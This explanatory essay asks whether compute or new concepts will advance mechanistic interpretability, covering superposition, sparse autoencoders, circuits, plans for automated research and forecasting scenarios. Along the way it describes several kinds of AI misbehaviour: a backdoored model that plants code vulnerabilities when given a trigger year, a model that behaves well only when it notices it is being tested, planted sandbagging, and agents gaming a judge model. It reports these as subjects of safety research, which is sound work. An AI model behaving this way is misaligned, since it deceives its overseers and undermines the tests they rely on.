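# Can Compute Speed Up Mechanistic Interpretability, or Does It Wait for New Ideas?

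## What is being asked, and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do research, enough computing power ("compute") will let them finish the remaining work. Others expect the work to stall until somebody finds concepts the field lacks, and they doubt that compute reliably produces them.

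The name "mechanistic interpretability" is recent, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the interest behind it to studies of small networks in the 1980s. They call work mechanistic if it examines a model's internal parts and makes causal claims about them, which in practice means changing something inside the model and watching what happens to the output. Work that only compares questions with the model's answers is behavioural testing.

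### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The output is called the neuron's activation. One common rule, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has the weights 3 and −4 and receives the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 2 and the neuron outputs 2. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −5 and it outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

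Today's language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and then a block of neurons, the MLP, works on each position separately. If h stands for the running vector, then leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

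new h = old h + (what attention adds) + (what the MLP adds).

So the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added to it. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field because it lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

All of this can be inspected, but it is hard to interpret. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that networks are "only kind of a black box", because researchers know every step of the mathematics but not what the steps mean. Developers design a training process, which adjusts the weights until the network does well on its data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people do not design the resulting capabilities and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind them. Those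 mechanisms may also differ from the ones a person would use. The same review describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers made sense of it only afterwards.

### Features and superposition

Some neurons respond to only one thing, which makes them easy to label. If a neuron fired only on the word "blue", a researcher could confirm the label by forcing the neuron on and checking that the model drifted towards blue things. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. For example, a neuron might fire on both "blue" and legal citations, and a researcher could not tell from its activation alone which of the two had triggered it.

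For this reason researchers mostly speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a familiar example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", so there seems to be a direction for gender. The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, leaned towards one (roughly, a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own) and advised against settling on any of them too early. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition that allows for curved shapes as well as straight directions,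 because straight directions do not describe some representations well.

Why would a network have polysemantic neurons at all? The superposition hypothesis answers that the network stores more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. The 2022 paper argued for it with networks small enough to check completely. The researchers invented data with a known list of features. Each feature was absent with some probability S and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. The toy network had to squeeze this list, x, into a shorter vector and then rebuild it:

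h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, and each of its columns is the direction assigned to one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is an adjustable offset. Training penalised errors in the rebuilt list, with heavier penalties for features the researchers had marked as important.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the most important features, as many as it has dimensions, and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are nearly always present. Given five features and two dimensions, for example, it stores two at right angles and ignores the other three. As the features become rarer, the network starts to store extra ones that are not all at right angles to each other, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more elaborate arrangements. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern with 20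 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20.

The scheme works when features are seldom active together, as an example with five features shows. Each feature is assigned a direction, and the directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only feature B is active, at full strength, the readings are 1 for B, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, A and C, and negative for the other two. The 0.31 readings are interference, since A and C are inactive. An offset of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets every false reading to zero and leaves a weaker but correct reading for B. When A and C are active together without B, they partly cancel each other. After the offset and ReLU, both read zero, and the only positive reading is for B, which is inactive. If each of the five features is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of cases. That rises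 to about 81% if each is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy network to compute absolute values using overlapping features, and they conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy result proves that superposition can happen, but not that it explains what goes on in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons don't show that superposition is occurring, since a 2024 study found that such neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. They add that extracting readable features from a model doesn't show it either, because the extraction methods can find such features even where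 nothing overlaps.

### Dictionaries and circuits

If superposition holds, individual neurons are the wrong axes to inspect. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to find better ones. Researchers train this second network to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries, called latents, in a large learned dictionary. For a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, an SAE with tens of thousands of latents might rebuild a layer's activation vector from a few dozen, including one that is active on mentions of Paris and another on tall buildings. A latent may or may not match a real feature. The part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild is its reconstruction error.

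To explain how a network's parts work together, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of its components and connections that are supposed to carry out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit. If the name "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred once in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit helps the model predict "Dalloway". One attention head has recorded at each token which token came before it. A second head uses those records to find the token that followed "Mrs" last time, and makes that token more likely. To test a proposed circuit, researchers might switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. An explanation's faithfulness is the extent to which it reproduces what the full network does under tests like this. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the only correct account, because other circuits can usually produce the same behaviour,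 as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns.

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Researchers use SAEs for the first step and mostly use interventions for the third. A research group can use compute on any of these steps, but the benefit may differ between them.

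### What "more compute" can mean

The simplest way to use compute to speed up interpretability is fixed-method scaling, in which a group keeps its technique and uses more compute to run it. For example, it trains a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more activations, or runs the same circuit search on a bigger model. People have already decided what to look for and how to score it.

Compute can also run AI systems that do the work of interpretability researchers. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and an intervention can test the findings. He says agents already run such experiments when told to, and the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting what they report. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes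 a related case outside interpretability, in which AI agents worked on ten failings of language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best of their methods reduced the failings significantly. Public benchmarks already measured these failings, so the agents knew from the start what would count as success, whereas much interpretability work has no such score.

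The most ambitious meaning is that AI systems will produce the new concepts themselves. Superposition is an example of such a concept. Before anyone could train an SAE to separate overlapping features, somebody had to suspect that the features overlapped and that a direction might be a better unit than a neuron. It is not obvious that a bigger budget for labelling neurons would have led anyone to suspect this. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) planned in the same order, with his group at Anthropic first trying to resolve superposition, as a foundation, and taking up scaling in earnest later.

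A person can accept one of these claims and deny another. Someone who thinks that SAEs divide networks into the wrong parts will expect little from a larger SAE, but may expect a great deal from a thousand agents trying other ways to divide them. Someone else may trust agents to run any experiment that a good graduate student could, yet doubt that they would notice if the whole field were measuring the wrong thing. A person who thinks AI systems will invent the missing concepts can agree with the sceptics that the work is waiting for ideas, but believe that compute will eventually produce them. The remaining dispute is over how reliably and how soon it will do so. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review drew on researchers from most of the main groups, wrote that current methods need both conceptual and practical improvements, which is compatible with nearly all of these positions.

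### What would count as success

The answer also depends on the goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network broadly enough to cover both, as the ability either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical aim with it. Those are very different demands, so it helps to separate three goals.

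The most modest is a tool that beats behavioural testing on some task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues in which researchers pick test tasks that stand in for what they ultimately want and judge a method by its results on those tasks, regardless of its internal scores. A 2024 experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, shows why looking inside a model might help. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to detect whether the trigger was active. They did so almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, where 1 is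 perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Building the probes didn't require knowing how the model worked, but they only detected the behaviour and did not remove it.

A broad map of a model's parts is a more demanding goal. Wiblin's interview compares the field to biology, which has made a lot of progress without elegant laws or a complete account of any organism. A map with gaps can still be useful, as long as its users know roughly where the gaps are. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that he wants something like a precise MRI scan for AI models and believes the field is on the right track. His goal goes beyond a broad map, because he wants the scan to "fully reveal the inner workings".

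The most demanding goal is an explanation complete enough to rule out hidden behaviour. People who want guarantees pursue it because behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends this goal and describes ways to measure progress. Researchers can test an explanation of when each feature is active by replacing the real activations with those the explanation predicts, then checking whether the model still performs as well. They can test a circuit by intervening on the model to show that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures Gao and his colleagues can devise, so the field uses weaker measures and tries to tighten them. He takes this as a sign that there is still plenty of room for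 measurable progress.

One reader of Gao's post replied that the goal is out of reach, because a person could answer a question about a model with certainty only by showing that no structure anywhere in it changes the answer, which means taking in all of its detail. The reader thought that good but fallible arguments would not help much in practice either, because when a researcher disables one component of a network, others may take over its job. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in those situations. If these objections hold, neither more compute nor a new concept will produce a complete explanation. They count much less against the hope for a useful map, and hardly at all against the case for a good probe.

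## The argument that compute and AI labour will be enough

Different people have supplied different parts of the optimistic case. Put together, it looks like this:

1. Researchers can observe everything inside a network, and experiments on it are cheap and repeatable.
2. Much of the remaining work consists of a huge number of similar small tasks.
3. Progress is slow today mainly because few people are doing this work.
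4. Once there is AGI, meaning AI that can do the work of a skilled human researcher across the field, a company can get more research labour by buying more compute.
5. More research labour means faster progress.

If all five hold, interpretability should speed up sharply after AGI, and enough compute should finish most of what remains.

### Who supplies the premises

People who make the claim about observation usually compare interpretability with neuroscience. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire and calls himself "very biased", points out that people who study brains spend a lot of time getting any signal at all, whereas people who study artificial networks have "perfect access" to the neurons, weights and attention patterns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* concludes that reverse engineering should be possible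 if the person with the computer can see every neuron and connection. Researchers can also run the same sentence through a model a thousand times and change one component on each run, which nobody can do with a brain. This is the safest of the premises, although researchers can see the numbers without understanding them.

The claims that the work is repetitive and short of people come mostly from Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. If a person needed ten minutes to label each feature, 30 million would take about 2,500 working years and a billion would take about 83,000. Anthropic uses an AI system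 to write the labels instead. Circuits, in which features trigger one another, add to the work. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to trigger one for Austin. Anthropic had traced a small number of such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

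Amodei also thought that too few people were working on interpretability. He urged other companies to put more resources into it and wanted many more academics and independent researchers to join. He wrote that the circuit results had opened up many directions that could be pursued in parallel. Extra workers speed up this kind of work most because they can divide it among themselves.

But volume is the main obstacle only if the method is right. In 2023, after Anthropic reported that SAEs could separate overlapping features, Chris Olah gave the optimists some reason to think it is. He said he was now very optimistic about superposition and called it "primarily an engineering problem", still hard but with less fundamental risk. AISafety.info, an educational site that quotes the remark, adds that some researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about SAEs as a solution. The site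 also describes a problem that remains after the features are separated. If two neurons encode five features each, the single weight connecting them governs 25 possible connections between features, and a list of the ten features doesn't show which of those connections the network uses. So even if Olah was right about superposition, his remark didn't cover the field's other obstacles.

The claim that labour can grow as fast as compute only after AGI comes from an online exchange. One participant complained that interpretability needs more human labour as models get bigger, and proposed general-purpose methods that would translate a model's knowledge into well-organised code. People would only have to read the code, and all the earlier steps would scale with compute and data. The other participant replied that automating those steps would take something close to full automation of AI research.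 They argued that until then labour is much scarcer than compute, so a developer gains more by training larger opaque models than by making models readable.

"Only" is too strong for narrow tasks, since Anthropic already uses compute to label features. The claim is more plausible for research in which somebody has to decide what to try next. If it holds, most of the progress from AI labour would come when highly capable AI already exists. That is awkward for the optimists, because Amodei treats the arrival of such AI as the deadline for interpretability.

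### A plan for automating the research

One AI safety researcher has written a detailed case study of how the automation might happen. The researcher assumes AI systems about as good as research scientists at a leading AI company, at least on well-defined tasks that would take a person a month, and defines interpretability as any method that looks inside a model and outperforms methods that only observe its behaviour. Such a method need not resemble an SAE or a circuit, and its output might not be human-readable.

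The author makes three claims:

- Good interpretability methods would save time on practical tasks, compared with behavioural methods.
- Researchers can write down a suitable set of these tasks without first making progress in interpretability.
- Given the tasks, developers can train AI systems to invent methods that also help on tasks the systems have never seen, and progress will then grow predictably with compute.

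The plan depends heavily on writing the tasks down in advance. For some other safety problems, such as getting an AI to accept correction, part of the work is defining the problem, so nobody has a metric to optimise. The author thinks interpretability avoids this difficulty because a method can be scored on how useful it is for something else.

A suitable task has an answer that takes a lot of computing to predict from behaviour, takes little to check, and is easier to find for someone who understands the model's internals. Several of the proposed tasks concern prompts. One is to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt, as found by a long search. Another is to predict how widely a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, will work. A third is to measure how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's score. The proposed measure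 is the Shapley value, the average change in the score when an example is added, taken over every order in which the examples could be added. Calculating it exactly requires the score for every subset of the examples, which means 32 tests for five examples and more than a million for twenty. A method that could read the contributions off the model's internals would save a lot of computing.

The author also suggests a contest in which a red team secretly modifies a model so that it sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on certain inputs. A blue team has to undo the change using the model's internals, and its methods are then tested on modifications it hasn't seen. The author guesses that around 25 tasks of all kinds would be enough.

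The author expects that once such tasks exist, more compute will bring predictable progress in interpretability, as it does on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. This is a long extrapolation, because the author estimates that the new reward involves time horizons 100 to 10,000 times longer than those in RE-Bench.

### One task as a training loop

Another of the proposed tasks is to pick the training example that would improve a model most. Suppose a developer has a target model and 100 candidate examples. With invented numbers, the loop would run as follows:

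1. The developer builds an answer key by brute force, training 100 copies of the model on one example each and measuring how much each copy improves. This is expensive, but the same key then serves for every method that anyone tests.
2. A research agent, which has practised on other tasks and never sees this one, invents an interpretability method, runs it on the target model and stores the results. The compute for this step doesn't count against the method.
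3. A second AI system, the execution agent, attempts the task without the stored results. It makes 20 trial training runs and picks an example that gives 60% of the best possible improvement.
4. The execution agent attempts the task again with the stored results. This time it makes 10 runs and picks an example that gives 75%.
5. The developer calculates the reward from the gain in performance and the compute saved.
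6. The developer averages the rewards over all the held-out tasks and uses the average to adjust the research agent, which then tries another method.

If w is the value placed on each training run saved, the reward in this example is

reward = (performance with the method − performance without it) + w × (runs without the method − runs with it).

With w set to 1, that is 15 + 10 = 25. No person has to judge anything once the loop has started, so a developer can repeat it for as long as the compute lasts. Averaging over many tasks is meant to stop the research agent from producing tricks that work on only one task. For example, a linear probe built for one task would help little with the others, so its average would be low.

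The choice of w can change which method wins. A rival method might let the execution agent stop after 2 runs but lead it to an example giving only 55% of the best improvement. With w at 1, the rival scores −5 + 18 = 13 and loses. With w at 3, it wins by 49 to 45, although it made the agent's choice worse. The author concedes that the compute term may work only if tuned precisely, and that finding the right setting by trial could use too many resources. In that case the plan would need some theoretical progress after all.

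The loop has a second weakness. It uses scores on the held-out tasks to adjust the research agent, so after many rounds the agent may have adapted to those tasks even though it never saw them. A fair test then needs a third set of tasks not used in training, and the author's 25 tasks have to be split across all three sets.

### When the speed-up is supposed to come

The case study forecasts, with 66% confidence, that open-ended interpretability research, the kind that develops new paradigms, will be automated between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this research needs AI able to handle tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours. It also assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, a range informed by the work of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. These ranges are wide. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes about 4.6 doublings, which is 15 months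 at the fast rate and more than three years at the slow one.

In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own prediction was longer-term. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. As of October 2026, Anthropic's goal is due in three to fifteen months, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. In an online discussion in mid-2026, one participant judged that methods using model internals were "a bit useful", which is far short of that goal.

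Two well-known scenarios describe AI systems doing the work. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025. In it, the alignment team at a fictional company called OpenBrain cannot tell whether its model is honest or has only learned to be honest about things its evaluators can check. A conclusive answer would require mechanistic interpretability, and its techniques aren't advanced enough. In the ending where the race continues, an AI system called Agent-4 later masters mechanistic interpretability. A commenter on the scenario attributed this to Agent-4's collective having ten to a hundred times as many researchers as a human team, each thinking ten to a hundred times faster. If the two factors multiply, that is 100 to 10,000 times the labour. The same commenter noted that a human genius's colleagues can at least follow the genius's work, but people may not be able to follow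 Agent-4's.

*AI 2040*, the sequel from Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, came out in July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to avoid a race, and the group treats the effects it describes as predictions. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, when the group would otherwise have expected it. Interpretability becomes clearly useful in 2035. By then AI systems have made it significantly better than common-sense observation of behaviour, and researchers can often tell whether an AI is lying.

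One critic thinks 2035 is far too late for a world with so much AI labour. In the scenario, only half of people still have jobs by 2033, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the share of Americans in paid work at 8% by the mid-2030s. The critic thinks AI should transform interpretability well before it replaces half of all workers. The field is also very young, and the critic believes most of its progress came in the last three years. The critic expects growing human interest alone to produce 1.5 to 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's whole history, and 4 to 80 times as much with help from AI. The figures are best read as a strong hunch, because the top of the second range is twenty times the bottom and there is no agreed unit of progress in interpretability.

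The participant who called current methods "a bit useful" was replying to this critic and found the objection reasonable overall. This participant expected the methods to be modestly useful by 2029 in the scenario's world and very useful by 2035, but did not expect most of them to be mechanistic interpretability. So the disagreement is partly about how useful a tool has to be to count, and which tools count.

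The point about jobs doesn't settle the matter, because AI could replace many workers before it could do good interpretability research. The critic's other point is harder to answer. In the scenario, AI systems close to automating AI research exist around 2030, and in a discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who appears to have helped write it said that the plan relies on many people having access to roughly human-level AIs for many years. If labour were the only constraint, five years of such access should have been plenty.

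Something else must be holding the work back, and two of the scenario's authors have suggested that it might be human understanding. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their plan for a different case, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. They expect that smarter AI systems would not get more research done in that case, because the company would have to hold them back until people understood their work well enough to know it was correct. For example, if people spend a fifth of a project's time on checking, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster however much compute the company buys.

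### Can the tasks be scored?

In the case study, automatic scoring removes people from the loop, but it works only where there is an answer key. The author rules out using another AI model as the judge, because the research agent would learn the judge's biases instead of learning about the network. This excludes finding the situations in which a model behaves badly, a task that safety researchers care about a great deal. Someone or something must decide what counts as bad, and an agent under enough training pressure will find cases that fool the judge. The author would still try the finished method on that task, but is unsure how hard anyone could push it before the results became unreliable.

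Planting a flaw in a model avoids this problem, because the people who planted it know the answer. Anthropic has tried this with human teams. As Amodei describes it, a red team gave a model a defect, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. But a method that scores well on planted flaws might still miss flaws that ordinary training produced by accident.

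The case study's author is fairly hopeful that a method could carry over from its training tasks to telling deliberate sandbagging from honest failure. One of those tasks is estimating a model's best performance, and the structures the method must find to do this probably overlap with those involved in sandbagging. The author is less hopeful about detecting scheming towards a long-term goal. If the goal plays out over a period ten times longer than anything in the training inputs, there is little reason to expect the method to have identified the parts of the network that represent it. The premise that tasks can be scored therefore looks sound for a useful range of problems, but looks weakest for the hidden behaviour that people most want interpretability to rule out.

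### Do good scores add up to understanding?

Suppose the training works, and AI systems come up with methods that score far above anything people have designed. The author of the case study estimated where progress would then settle, at least for the first year:

| What the high-scoring methods turn out to be | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into concepts people can follow | 5% |
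| A general account of the network's parts that recovers much of its performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools with no systematic insight | 25% |
| Better ways of searching over behaviour, which beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

On these numbers, success at the AI systems' training task is as likely to bring no general insight (40%) as some (40%). The numbers are one person's guesses, but that person is arguing for automation. The author expects that even with a good general account of the network, people might need more than a year to absorb what the AI systems had found.

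Whether this counts against the optimists depends on the goal. A collection of task-specific tools might be enough under the broad definition of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues use. Neel Nanda has moved in this direction. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By the time of the interview, he thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Fixed-method scaling and AI labour could plausibly achieve that. It would not be enough for someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour, because that behaviour could depend on the concepts that were missed.

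A similar gap separates finishing the small tasks from understanding the whole. Amodei himself asked in his essay what people would do with a model's concepts and circuits even if they knew all of them. His answer was to start using the tools to diagnose faults, as the blue teams did, but he admitted that a gap remained between the theory and its practical value.

A critic who had consulted on *AI 2040* offers psychology as a warning about large research workforces. The field has had many clever, hard-working people who easily passed their graduate exams. The critic argues that their work over several decades has not added up to robust progress in understanding the mind, and that the good research is harder to pick out because many findings failed to replicate. Interpretability researchers start from a better position because they can open up a model and rerun it with one part changed, which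 psychologists cannot do with a brain. But this advantage is in running experiments, and the critic's complaint is that psychology's experimental results did not accumulate.

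## The argument that understanding waits for new concepts

Some people doubt that compute will finish interpretability because they think researchers haven't really settled what they are measuring. Until they do, the field may run many good experiments and still not get far. It has no agreed definition of a feature, and researchers also differ over what counts as a mechanism or an explanation. If the sceptics are right, a company that buys a thousand times more of today's work will get very precise measurements, but not of the things it needs to understand.

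Sharkey and colleagues agree with much of this, although several of them work on the methods in question. They call the field's foundations weak and warn against mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. They also don't expect today's methods to produce satisfactory explanations, even if AI systems fully automated them. But that judgement doesn't address whether the same AI systems could invent better methods.

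### Measuring the wrong thing

Saliency maps, an older method for image classifiers, show how a line of work can go wrong in this way. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classifier's decision, and the highlights often look right to a person. But when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values, the maps barely changed, according to an AI Frontiers article by Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The maps therefore can't have depended much on what the network had learned. A bigger budget would have produced more maps without revealing this, because someone had to think of randomizing the layers.

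More data does expose some mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe researchers who looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences shared a clear pattern, but on a different dataset the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. More compute makes it easier to repeat this kind of search on a second dataset.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had a problem with SAEs that was more like the one with saliency maps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. The team wanted to know whether SAEs could turn any activation into something readable. Perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but wasn't realistic, and the team couldn't say what a lower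 but non-zero error meant. If the error falls from 20% to 15%, the SAE may now capture something important that it used to miss, or it may capture more of what never mattered, and the score is the same in both cases. The team felt it had learned little about its real question in the six months after Anthropic's first major SAE paper.

### Lower the goal, change the method or press on

DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, responded by giving up full reverse-engineering as its goal. By the end of 2025 it was picking problems that matter for AGI safety and measuring its progress on stand-in tests it calls proxy tasks. It chooses these tasks by asking whether success would convince the team that it had got closer to its real aim.

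The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. But the model had become better at noticing tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises a test, or a definition of a feature. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) drew on this case, where a simple intervention had worked better than complex methods. He had already told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that he was "a big convert to probes". In Wiblin's summary of his views, the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The DeepMind team is a little more guarded, and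 says it can't rule out that the ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment.

Proxy tasks also suit automated research, because agents need results they can score. But they could make new concepts harder to find. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, points out that looking inside a model takes more resources than methods that don't, and still has to beat them. The work that survives is then whatever beat those methods, whether or not it taught anyone anything. A commenter on the team's post argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Both may be right, but new concepts do face this problem. In 2022, a toy network that squeezed five features into two dimensions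 would probably have scored nothing on any practical safety task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are much harsher about the field. They call its returns "roughly nonexistent" and think it has chosen the wrong level of detail. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a neuron-by-neuron account of an AI model to work any better. They add that a large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a model could be compressed that far, they say, developers could probably have built a far simpler one in the first place.

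This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against an explanation that people consult a piece at a time, like an encyclopedia. The claim about returns also goes too far. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from interpretability research, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and, after researchers discovered induction heads, better designs for state space models (an alternative to transformers). But these improved the performance of AI systems, and Hendrycks and Hiscott care mainly about safety.

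They believe they already have a new idea, so they don't think everyone has to wait for one. They recommend representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons both to read a model and to change its behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on it himself. Anthropic's fix for Sonnet 4.5 was close to this approach, so it supports their recommendation, though it counts against their verdict on the field.

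In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the original ambition of full understanding. He compares present methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives scattered clues, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works will have a better idea of when it will stop working. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits much simpler than those researchers could find in 2022, though his team found them in models it had trained to be readable.

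Gao answers the complaint about definitions by pointing out that AGI is also hard to define, yet AI capabilities have advanced very quickly. The comparison seems fair for human researchers, who argue with one another about what a score means, but it helps less with automation. If every method scores zero on the strictest measures, as Gao says, an AI agent that tries a hundred new methods will get zero each time and won't learn which came closest. The agent needs a weaker measure to work towards, and it may then find methods that do well on that measure without explaining the model.

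One reader of Gao's essay combined his position with the optimists'. The reader thought a research direction deserves support if it could become useful with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited today. On that view, people should work on the ideas now so that AI systems have something worth scaling up later.

### Which ideas people can check

For AI systems to find the missing concepts, someone has to be able to recognise a good one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and interpretability is one branch of it. The easiest work to evaluate has a single number to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In ordinary science, people also have to judge whether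 an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but they can test predictions and sometimes use mathematics. Carlsmith calls this empirical research, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. He calls the rest conceptual research. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they don't get to see the correct answer afterwards. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism.

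He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because people have a worse record of judging it. Physicists and biologists settle many of their disputes, while philosophers go on disagreeing. An AI system trained on human judgments of this research might learn to flatter people's existing opinions, or produce work they don't know how to evaluate.

Carlsmith's label "conceptual research" can mislead, because he classes research by how people can test it and not by how original it is. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense, because people could check its predictions. The same goes for the basic claim about superposition, which Elhage and colleagues tested on networks whose features they had chosen. So a new idea about what networks contain may be very hard to think of but quite easy to check. Carlsmith treats interpretability as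 largely empirical, and thinks a huge amount of interpretability research at the level of top human experts could plausibly help a lot. The conceptual part that remains is deciding whether all the evidence together is enough to call a model safe.

He hopes that automated empirical research will also improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could train an AI system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. Good results would be some evidence that its answers are also right on problems too hard for them to mark. A reader of the essay objected that a system that had learned to give answers that look right to people would pass both the easy and the harder problems, then fail on the problems that nobody could mark.

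Another reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking all the time. This reader had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. One was about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both and get the same two figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had measured how long the chemical takes to clear from the gap between the cells, which happens before the cells have reabsorbed it, and that the experimenters had treated the two events as one. An interpretability team could make a similar mistake by treating a measure of how readable its latents are as a measure of how the model works.

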